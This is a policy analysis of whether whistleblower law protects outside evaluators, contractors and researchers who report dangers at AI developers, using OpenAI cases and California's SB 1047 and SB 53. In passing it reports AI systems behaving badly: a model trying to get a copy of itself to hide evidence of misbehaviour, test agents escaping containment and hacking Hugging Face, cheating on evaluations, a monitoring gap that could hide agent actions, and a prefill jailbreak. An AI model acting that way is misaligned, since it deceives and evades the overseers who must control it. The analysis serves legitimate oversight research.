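# Whistleblower protection for outside auditors and evaluators of AI developers

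## Who outside evaluators are and what whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing from retaliation by those they report. Legislatures wrote most of these laws for employees, who can sue if their company fires them for telling the authorities that it broke the law. Companies that develop advanced AI models also show unreleased models and internal records to people they do not employ. Some of these people work for non-profit testing organisations, some have individual contracts, and some are unpaid. If one of them reports that a developer has hidden a danger, many whistleblower laws do not protect that person, and the wording of others leaves it unclear whether they do.

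### What outside evaluators do and see

An outside evaluator tests a developer's models, or examines its safety practices, with the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside evaluation. Independent laboratories design and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance in biology or hacking. Methodology reviewers check the developer's own experiments. OpenAI used them for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, because few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. Subject experts try tasks from their own field and report in surveys how much the model helped. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessors bring independent methods and specialised expertise, but that they complement rather than replace internal safety work.

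Outside evaluators can see much more than the public, which sees the finished product and whatever the developer publishes about its safety. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces as it reasons towards an answer (METR, 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they use and monitor AI within the company. METR's *Updates* also list a three-week exercise in which a staff member looked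 for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Someone with this kind of access can compare a developer's public statements with the test results. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what such a person might notice: a developer reports its results selectively, sets up an evaluation so that it predictably understates what the model can do, misrepresents results to a regulator, or releases a system after tests flagged substantial risks. Outsiders without access would have trouble spotting any of this. Public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

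Outside evaluators agree to secrecy in exchange for access. An access agreement is the written contract, paid or unpaid, under which a developer gives an outsider non-public models or information. Developers usually draft these case by case and the public rarely sees the terms, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI has published some excerpts from its own agreements. They define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, and they require OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who reveals only the result of their own test may therefore be in breach. One excerpt permits disclosures that a law or a court order requires, but none mentions voluntary reports to a regulator.

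The terms on what evaluators may disclose have shifted mostly in their favour. When METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. The four companies in the 2026 pilot could not veto the joint report, but each could redact its own information.

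Evaluation organisations, which employ evaluators and sign these agreements, also bind their staff to secrecy. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation can see the unreleased model's output, everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and staff must not comment on developers based on non-public information. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also mean that very few people could have made any given report, so a developer that learns of one can probably guess its source.

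### The parts of a whistleblower law

The personal scope of a whistleblower law determines who it protects. The United Nations Convention against Corruption refers to "any person" who reports, but national laws tend to be narrower. Many define an employee as someone who works under another's direction in return for pay. *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a guide for legislators from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, considers that definition too narrow for whistleblower protection. Its model law adds contractors, people who work under a contractor's supervision, unpaid volunteers and non-executive directors. Most US federal whistleblower laws, by contrast, grant no rights beyond the employment context, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

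Whistleblower laws differ in material scope, meaning what a person may report. The main difference is whether they protect only reports of illegal conduct or also reports of danger. California's general whistleblower statute covers only illegal conduct, while an Illinois statute also covers an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. The difference matters for AI because a company can take serious risks without breaking any law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a developer that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can, with some coaxing, help a person make biological weapons. The California statute would not protect a staff member who reported this unless the release violated some law or regulation.

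Whatever the subject of the report, a whistleblower usually needs only a reasonable belief that it is true, even if it turns out to be wrong. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, explain this standard as what a reasonable person of similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. They also warn about "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their jobs. Some laws protect it poorly, so an employer can argue that a safety tester who raised an alarm was only doing their job. This argument is also a problem for outside evaluators, because their job is to find bad results.

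A law also specifies protected channels, the recipients to whom a person may report with legal protection. UNODC recommends protecting reports within the workplace, reports to an authority and, under certain conditions, disclosures to the public. Some American laws protect reports only to particular recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general. For an outside evaluator, an "internal" report could mean one to a manager at the evaluation organisation or one to a hotline at the developer. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This removes one threat of liability but does not stop anyone from dismissing the reporter or cancelling a contract.

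Whistleblower laws also differ on the burden of proof. Retaliation is harm done to someone because of a report, and the parties normally dispute whether the report was the cause. Ganz and Koch favour a two-step test that several American laws already use. The whistleblower first shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer can then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Other laws require the whistleblower to prove more at the outset, while UNODC's model law presumes that harm following a report is retaliation until someone proves otherwise.

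A whistleblower who wins a claim typically gets the job back, lost wages, compensation and legal fees. These remedies suit employees, but an unpaid evaluator has no wages to recover, and "reinstatement" would require a court to order the developer to restore access to its models. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that the time limit for a claim ranges from 30 days to three years, depending on the federal law, and that one statute for intelligence staff forbids retaliation but provides no way to seek relief. The law can also define retaliation narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that to use the federal civil service law, a person must be a covered employee, make a protected disclosure and suffer a personnel action. Ending an evaluator's access agreement is not a personnel action.

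Eligibility for an award is separate from protection against retaliation. A few American laws pay people whose information proves valuable to the government, usually with a share of the resulting penalties. These awards depend on what the report achieves, unlike protection, which depends on what happens to the reporter. Under UNODC's model law, protection holds even when the report leads to no investigation. An outsider might therefore collect an award but have no claim against the developer that cut them off, or win a retaliation claim under a law that pays no awards.

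### Five positions

Outsiders stand in different legal relations to a developer, and directors, who are insiders without being ordinary employees, raise some of the same problems.

| Position | Whose agreement, and with whom | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | The person's own paid contract with the developer | The developer cancels the contract or does not renew it |
| Employee of an evaluation organisation | An employment contract with the organisation | The organisation dismisses the researcher, perhaps under pressure from the developer |
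| Evaluation organisation | An access agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid | The developer ends access or sues |
| Unpaid adviser | An agreement to help the developer, without pay | The developer drops the adviser or sues for breach of confidence |
| Director | A seat on the developer's board | Shareholders or fellow directors remove the director |

Individual contractors are the most like employees, and laws that extend protection beyond employees tend to cover them first. Unpaid advisers are less like employees. Ganz and Koch observe that people who act in a voluntary capacity often fall outside existing protection, even when they are well placed to raise a safety concern. An adviser's work is also meant for the client, and the candour argument, which claims that clients tell auditors and advisers less if those people may report them, is most appealing for such work. Directors take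 part in running the company and owe it legal duties, so it is hard to describe them as workers under its direction. A law that protects "individuals" does not protect organisations.

Evaluators don't always fit one row. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate a hacking incident involving its AI agents. The Redwood employee was contracting with METR at the time, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so Redwood was their employer, METR was their client and OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry.

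Whistleblower law is hard to apply to employees of evaluation organisations, because it usually assumes that the company that did wrong is also the employer that might retaliate. A researcher who suspects a developer of wrongdoing works for the evaluation organisation, which has done nothing wrong, and not for the developer. Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to widen a pending federal bill to cover such researchers, conclude that the bill's current text gives them no protection against the developer.

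A claim against the organisation has the advantage that the organisation is the researcher's employer, but it may still fail. The law may protect only reports about the employer's own conduct, not the developer's. The organisation may also have an honest reason for the dismissal, because the developer has ended access and the researcher has no work left to do. If a court accepts that reason, the organisation will have a defence that results from the developer's retaliation.

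It is unclear whether the organisation is a partner or a contractor of the lab. Gitau and colleagues describe these arrangements as partnerships "(not a paid contract)" but a few lines later call the organisation a contractor. Under a law that covers the employees of contractors, which description applies could decide the case.

### How a developer can retaliate against an outsider

A developer can end an outside evaluator's access, refuse access to the next model, withdraw free computing credits, or ask the evaluator's organisation to assign a different researcher, though it cannot demote someone it does not employ. Because access is generally voluntary, the developer may not have to give a reason. In the 2026 pilot, METR let any participant withdraw silently, for any reason, until that participant had approved the release of its information.

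Losing access harms evaluators even when the developer pays them no fee. METR runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing from them, including roughly $400,000 of credits in the investigation at OpenAI. It has worked with only five developers on pilot risk assessments. The field is so small that a researcher's career in pre-release testing could end if two or three companies quietly stopped cooperating with them.

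The developer can also sue. An evaluator who reports confidential results appears to have broken the access agreement, and a lawsuit is expensive to defend even if the evaluator wins. UNODC lists blocklisting and legal action for breach of secrecy as retaliatory acts. In the United States, however, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds finds that protections generally cover only employment matters such as demotion, which leaves private-sector whistleblowers exposed to retaliatory suits.

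The possibility of retaliation can influence an evaluator even if no retaliation occurs. METR stands by its conclusions in the pilot, but it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An organisation that depends on good relations with developers has a motive to discourage its own staff from reporting, even if no developer asks it to.

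### The test case

Each law is tested against the same hypothetical case to see whom it protects, against whom, and for what disclosure. A researcher at a non-profit evaluation organisation tests an unreleased model under an unpaid access agreement and finds that the developer left an unfavourable result out of its published safety report. The researcher tells a public authority. The developer then ends the organisation's access, and the organisation dismisses the researcher.

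There are up to three claims here. The researcher may have one against the organisation for the dismissal and another against the developer for causing it. The organisation may also have a claim for the lost access, although it reported nothing. UNODC's model law would probably support all three, since it protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, extends protection to the legal entities they work for, and penalises "any person" who retaliates. But it is only a template, and legislatures can choose how much of it to adopt.

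A researcher's report that a developer omitted a result is open to dispute. If a law obliges the developer to publish accurate safety information, the omission may be a violation. If no such law applies, the researcher has to argue that the missing result reveals a danger, which an unfavourable result does not always do. The developer may also say that it left the figure out because it was unreliable, which could well be true. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither number robust. A researcher who reported the omission of a number like that could be mistaken but reasonable, so it matters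 a good deal whether the law requires reasonable belief or proof.

The variants change who reports the omitted result to the authority. A paid individual contractor loses a contract with the developer, so the developer is again both the wrongdoer and the retaliator, and the main question is whether the law covers contractors. An unpaid adviser loses access and future invitations but no income, and may have learned of the omission while helping the developer decide what to publish. A director learns of the omission from board papers and loses their seat after reporting it.

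## Two disputes over outside testing at OpenAI

Two disputes at OpenAI involved contact between outside evaluators and people inside the company. In 2022 OpenAI removed an unpaid tester of GPT-4 who had taken a safety concern to a board member. In 2026 it dismissed three of its safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. No court is known to have ruled on either dispute, so any account of how the law would treat them is partly inference.

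### An unpaid tester of GPT-4

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes testing GPT-4 months before the public knew about it. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI and was a small customer of OpenAI, which gave it early access to the model in August 2022. Labenz asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI let him into its "red team", a group of about 30 outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. He heard that OpenAI paid some of the others $100 an hour, but he never asked for money. He tested the model for two months, about 80 hours a week by his own estimate.

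OpenAI had trained the first version only to satisfy the user. When Labenz posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating AI leaders and named some. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse harmful requests. In a longer spoken account included in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Labenz says that this version refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but answered once he typed the first few words of a compliant reply for it. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, so he offered them screenshots.

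Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, and he told OpenAI that he supported the launch. But he was worried about the next model, because OpenAI's models seemed to be gaining power much faster than the company was learning to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for release and whether it had a plan for stronger models. The staff said they had a plan but could not tell him anything about it. He warned them he might have to take the matter to someone else, and by his account they neither encouraged this nor forbade it.

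Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board and not to go outside the company. His contacts put him in touch with a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. She promised to look into his concerns. Meanwhile, another red team member he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The staff who ran the programme called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him for talking to people outside the company. When the board member made inquiries, the staff told her that he was not to be trusted. She then wrote to Labenz that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

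OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so its reasons are known only through Labenz. Even on his telling, the company had a reasonable case. Before he reached the board, he had described a secret model's abilities to friends outside OpenAI who knew of it only through rumours. He thinks the tester who informed on him feared that such news would speed up a race to build powerful AI. Labenz told the staff that he had spoken only to a few trusted people and had not gone to the media. He later urged OpenAI to tell its testers more, and he says staff acknowledged that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

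Labenz's concerns were partly right. A few weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had tested. He concluded that he had seen the work at an early stage and that the company was more serious about safety than he had feared. But one prompt he had submitted, which told the model to trick a person into giving up sensitive information, worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023.

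### OpenAI's leverage over Labenz

Besides ending Labenz's access, OpenAI controlled how much he knew. It gave testers no information about launch plans and told them not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, so Labenz could not tell whether the company had already dealt with his concern. The board member asked the same staff he was worried about for their view of him, and the conversation ended because of their answer.

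Labenz's business gave OpenAI further leverage. Waymark built its product on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI featured the company on its website, which Labenz says made his team proud. After his removal he considered going to a large media outlet or a member of Congress, but he kept quiet for about a year, partly to avoid publicising criminal uses of the model and partly to avoid damaging the relationship with OpenAI. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone at OpenAI threatened Waymark. He told the story in November 2023, after the board had fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Labenz had judged that the relationship was no longer at risk.

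### Whether the law would have protected Labenz

Labenz would probably have had no claim under most American whistleblower laws in 2022. He was not an employee and had no paid contract for the testing, so of the five positions, his was closest to the unpaid adviser's. The UN model law would have protected him better because it covers volunteers.

The subject of his report would also have been a problem, because Labenz was not alleging a crime, and no American law at the time required a developer to show that it could control a model before releasing it. The Illinois standard of a "substantial and specific danger" comes closer to covering his report, but he considered GPT-4 safe enough to release, and a court might well find that a warning about its successor was not specific.

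Labenz would also have had trouble proving why OpenAI removed him. He had spoken to friends and to a board member, and the staff objected to his conversations with people outside the company. Under the two-step test, he would have to show that his report to the board contributed to the removal. OpenAI could reply that it would have removed him for the conversations with friends alone. This seems harsh, because he reached the board member only through those conversations, and outsiders often have no other way to learn whom to approach. A lawyer would have been a safer first contact, although the federal trade secret immunity might not have covered him, because he was not reporting a suspected violation of law.

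The researcher in the test case has a stronger report than Labenz did, because the missing result is a specific fact and the researcher takes it to a public authority. But an unpaid adviser who made the same report would still fall outside most laws, as Labenz did.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR investigate. A small team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, and METR published its report on 26 August.

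The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first it worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simpler and broader search. The additional data greatly improved the report, and providing it reflects well on OpenAI, but METR had no evident right to it.

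OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR kept the right to outline the terms of the work, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. As in the 2026 pilot with four companies, METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges an influence on its drafting and redactions. This time it was worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents.

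The investigators also had to question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth to understand how the company had put the data together. Their main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of its own safety researchers.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. All three went public on 8 October with posts on X and a letter to the company's safety leadership.

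The three fired researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak's post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces in full, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. He says it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case had less to do with evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a story by NPR, Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Wang had needed the access for earlier work and says the IT department never removed it.

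The researchers believe these were pretexts. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes he lost his job because of those warnings. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

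OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. The company's first statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter on AI, said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October OpenAI added that a thorough investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside evaluators as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field.

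OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. This policy is normal and may protect the researchers as well as the company, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a serious leak from a technical breach. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says its rules were clear, but at least two of the people who worked most closely with evaluators did not understand them that way.

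### Evaluators as recipients of insiders' reports

Korbak and Balesni were employees, so they would not face the problem Labenz would have faced over whether whistleblower protections cover someone in his position. For them, the more important question is whether an employee who passes information to an outside evaluator has used a protected channel.

Whether METR counts as a protected channel could decide a case. Suppose OpenAI dismissed Korbak because he told METR more than the company's rules allowed. If METR counted, and he had told it about something the law covers, giving that reason would come close to admitting retaliation. If METR did not count, it would be an ordinary reason to dismiss someone.

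Most laws would probably not protect an employee for reporting a concern to METR, because it is a private non-profit that cannot investigate a company without the company's consent, and it is not the employee's manager. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does not name outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith through its channels. The company's summary of the policy mentions managers, human resources, the compliance and legal teams, an anonymous hotline and government agencies, but not outside evaluators.

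An employee has a better argument for protection if the developer invited the evaluator in. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made Korbak its contact. Answering METR's questions is then much like cooperating with an internal inquiry, and a law that protects reports to people with authority to investigate might cover it. But METR had authority to investigate only the seven agreed questions. An employee who told METR that OpenAI had hidden a failure in its safeguards would have gone outside the scope of the inquiry, even though a whistleblower law ought to protect that kind of report.

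Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job could also help or hurt him. It is a good answer to a charge of misconduct, but under a law that gives little protection to speech made as part of a job, OpenAI could argue that he was doing routine work and not blowing the whistle. Korbak does not describe his conversations with METR as whistleblowing. He believes that the company punished him for concerns he had raised over several months, and reporting to an employer is a more conventional channel for whistleblowing. He would have to show that some law covers the subject of those concerns and that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could then try to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information, and it would have to produce the evidence that it has so far kept private.

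Making every evaluator a protected channel would have drawbacks. Evaluators work with several competing developers, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. If employees could legally tell an evaluator anything, developers might keep their staff away from evaluators. A narrower rule could protect employees who report a serious danger or a violation to an evaluator the developer has engaged. Leaks would be less likely under this rule because the evaluator would already be bound by confidentiality.

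### What access agreements control

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it did not. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work inside the company. Altman had promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

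Some of the restrictions concern conversations with employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR story (reposted by HeadTopics). OpenAI would therefore probably learn who had approached the evaluators before the evaluators heard the concern. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep rumours and honest mistakes out of a public report. But if an employee describes a problem that left no other trace, OpenAI can keep the description out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask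 to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

The terms on publication differ between engagements, even with the same developer.

| Engagement with OpenAI | What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Hugging Face incident, July to August 2026 | Any non-public information | The scope and terms in outline, and whether important redactions remain |
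| METR and Redwood Research, test of internal monitoring, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information; the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Nothing about individual redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo Research, four months from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
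| Transluce, six weeks from December 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right lets readers see that something is missing, but not what. The second exercise in the table shows how much can stay private. OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The company says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

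METR's own rules add to what the agreements require. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, covering unreleased models, its relationships with developers and its funding. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them that even saying it does not have access to a model can reveal something. METR limits what staff can say about developers but lets them discuss particular points, such as a component missing from a published safety policy. A METR researcher can therefore repeat very little of what an insider confides. The published parts of METR's confidentiality policy are about preventing leaks and do not mention reports to public authorities.

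The contract excerpts from OpenAI allow legally required disclosures, but an evaluator must try to limit them, seek confidential treatment for them, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This clause could soon matter because California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An agreement with this clause would let an evaluator hand over its records if the court ordered it to, but the clause would not cover volunteering the same records to the attorney general. For that, the evaluator would need a law that overrides the contract, as the pending federal AI whistleblower bill would for the people it covers.

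Access agreements can also create channels for raising concerns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also raise disagreements about access or redactions directly with the committee. This is an improvement on Labenz's experience, since he had to find a board member through friends and lost his place in the programme. However, the right comes from a contract with OpenAI and belongs to Transluce, not to its individual researchers.

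Suppose the researcher in the test case worked under Transluce's terms and the omitted result came from an internal-only model. The organisation could not publish the result but could give it to the committee. The published terms offer the researcher no protection for going to a public authority instead. They also let OpenAI vet each team member for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. If the longer assessment planned for 2027 has the same terms, OpenAI could reject the researcher on confidentiality grounds. The researcher would have no employment relationship with OpenAI on which to base a claim.

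## California's frontier AI law and the removal of contractors from it

California has twice come close to protecting outside evaluators who report dangers at AI developers. In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that treated some contractors and unpaid advisers as employees, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, had similar wording until early September 2025, when its author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that limited the protections to employees. Newsom signed the narrower version on 29 September.

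### The definition in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "employee" unusually broadly. The term covered corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the most expensive models. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. These people could tell the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if nobody had broken a law. The bill barred developers from preventing such reports or retaliating against the people who made them.

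An unpaid red-team member such as Nathan Labenz would have counted as an employee under this definition. But the main protection covered reports to the two state officials, and Labenz took his concern to a board member.

SB 1047 also covered people who work for a developer's contractors. Contractors could not stop their employees from reporting or punish them for it. The developer had to open its anonymous internal reporting process to those employees, with the same protection against retaliation that its own staff had. This would have suited researchers at evaluation organisations that counted as contractors. But the bill took its definition of "contractor" from a state law on public works, and a non-profit that tests a model for free might not have met it.

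Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for regulating models by size and cost while ignoring how people use them. The long extract quoted in *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, contains no objection to the whistleblower section.

### The drafts of SB 53

SB 53 began as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), written for an April hearing, justified the whistleblower part by arguing that most government bodies cannot evaluate AI models without inside information. The committee had received no timely opposition to the bill.

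By July the bill also required developers to publish safety documents, and its definition of "employee" was at least as broad as SB 1047's. It covered anyone who "performs services for an employer", including independent contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members involved with catastrophic risk.

A separate clause in the July draft covered evaluation organisations. It barred developers from using a contract or policy to stop an organisation that provided services related to catastrophic risk, or its employees, from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause applied even if the developer did not pay for the services, so METR would probably have qualified. But it only prohibited restrictions on disclosure, while the clause on employees also prohibited retaliation. An evaluation organisation could have reported a danger without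 breaching its access agreement, but the developer could then have ended the agreement.

Another July provision would have made developers publish any limits they had placed on an evaluator's ability to inform the public or government officials. The enacted law only requires large developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so they can keep the secrecy terms of their access agreements private.

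| Version | People protected against retaliation by the developer | Evaluation organisations and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | Employees and corporate officers; contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Protection for staff if the organisation is a contractor or subcontractor |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The same groups, with freelancers and board members named | No contract may stop them reporting, but retaliation is not prohibited |
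| SB 53, as enacted | Employees only | Nothing specific |

The California Legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections between the bill's 2 September and 5 September versions. A floor analysis of the earlier version (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) describes protections for "employees and contractors". The analysis of the later version (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025) lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" as the eleventh of thirteen amendments. Other amendments dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A separate measure, AB 1405, concerns AI auditors.

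The bill went back to the privacy committee on 11 September because the Assembly had amended it so heavily. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). That left very little time for public debate about removing contractors from the bill.

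### Who wanted contractors removed, and why

It is not publicly known who asked for the removal. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, asked Wiener, who said he could not recall the details. A spokesperson later said the office was unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener's office. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic wanted contractors excluded.

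Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation for removing contractors. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if too many people could claim protection, a very high number would use it unfairly. Two groups that had supported earlier drafts objected to the narrowing. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called it "concerning", and Oakland Privacy's Tracy Rosenberg was disappointed that the law covered only certain people in certain parts of a company.

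In July, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had raised a more technical objection, warning that calling contractors "employees" in this bill could cause disputes about their status elsewhere. The coalition suggested the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors, according to its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. This would have solved the labelling problem while still protecting contractors. The final bill instead used "covered employee" and left contractors out.

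The coalition also worried about trade secrets and reputations. It pointed out that even people "involved with" catastrophic risk could be a large group, since the phrase might cover anyone who tests a model. The concern is reasonable for contractors who work for several competitors, but the bill protected only reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to journalists or rivals. The enacted law also exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. With these safeguards, a contractor's report would be unlikely to expose a secret to competitors.

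The expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto associated whistleblower protection for contractors and third parties with "stronger accountability benefits", but recognised that wider coverage costs more. For example, a developer would have to notify more people of their rights and investigate more reports. However, the July draft had limited the cost by covering only contractors who worked on catastrophic risk, who are the most likely to notice a serious problem.

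Removing contractors did not satisfy the coalition, which argued in September that California's general whistleblower law was already robust and that illegality was a clearer test than danger. If legislators had accepted this argument, a safety tester would have had no protection for reporting a serious danger that involved no illegal act.

### The two tiers of the enacted law

The enacted law gives different rights to two groups of employees. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains the difference in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

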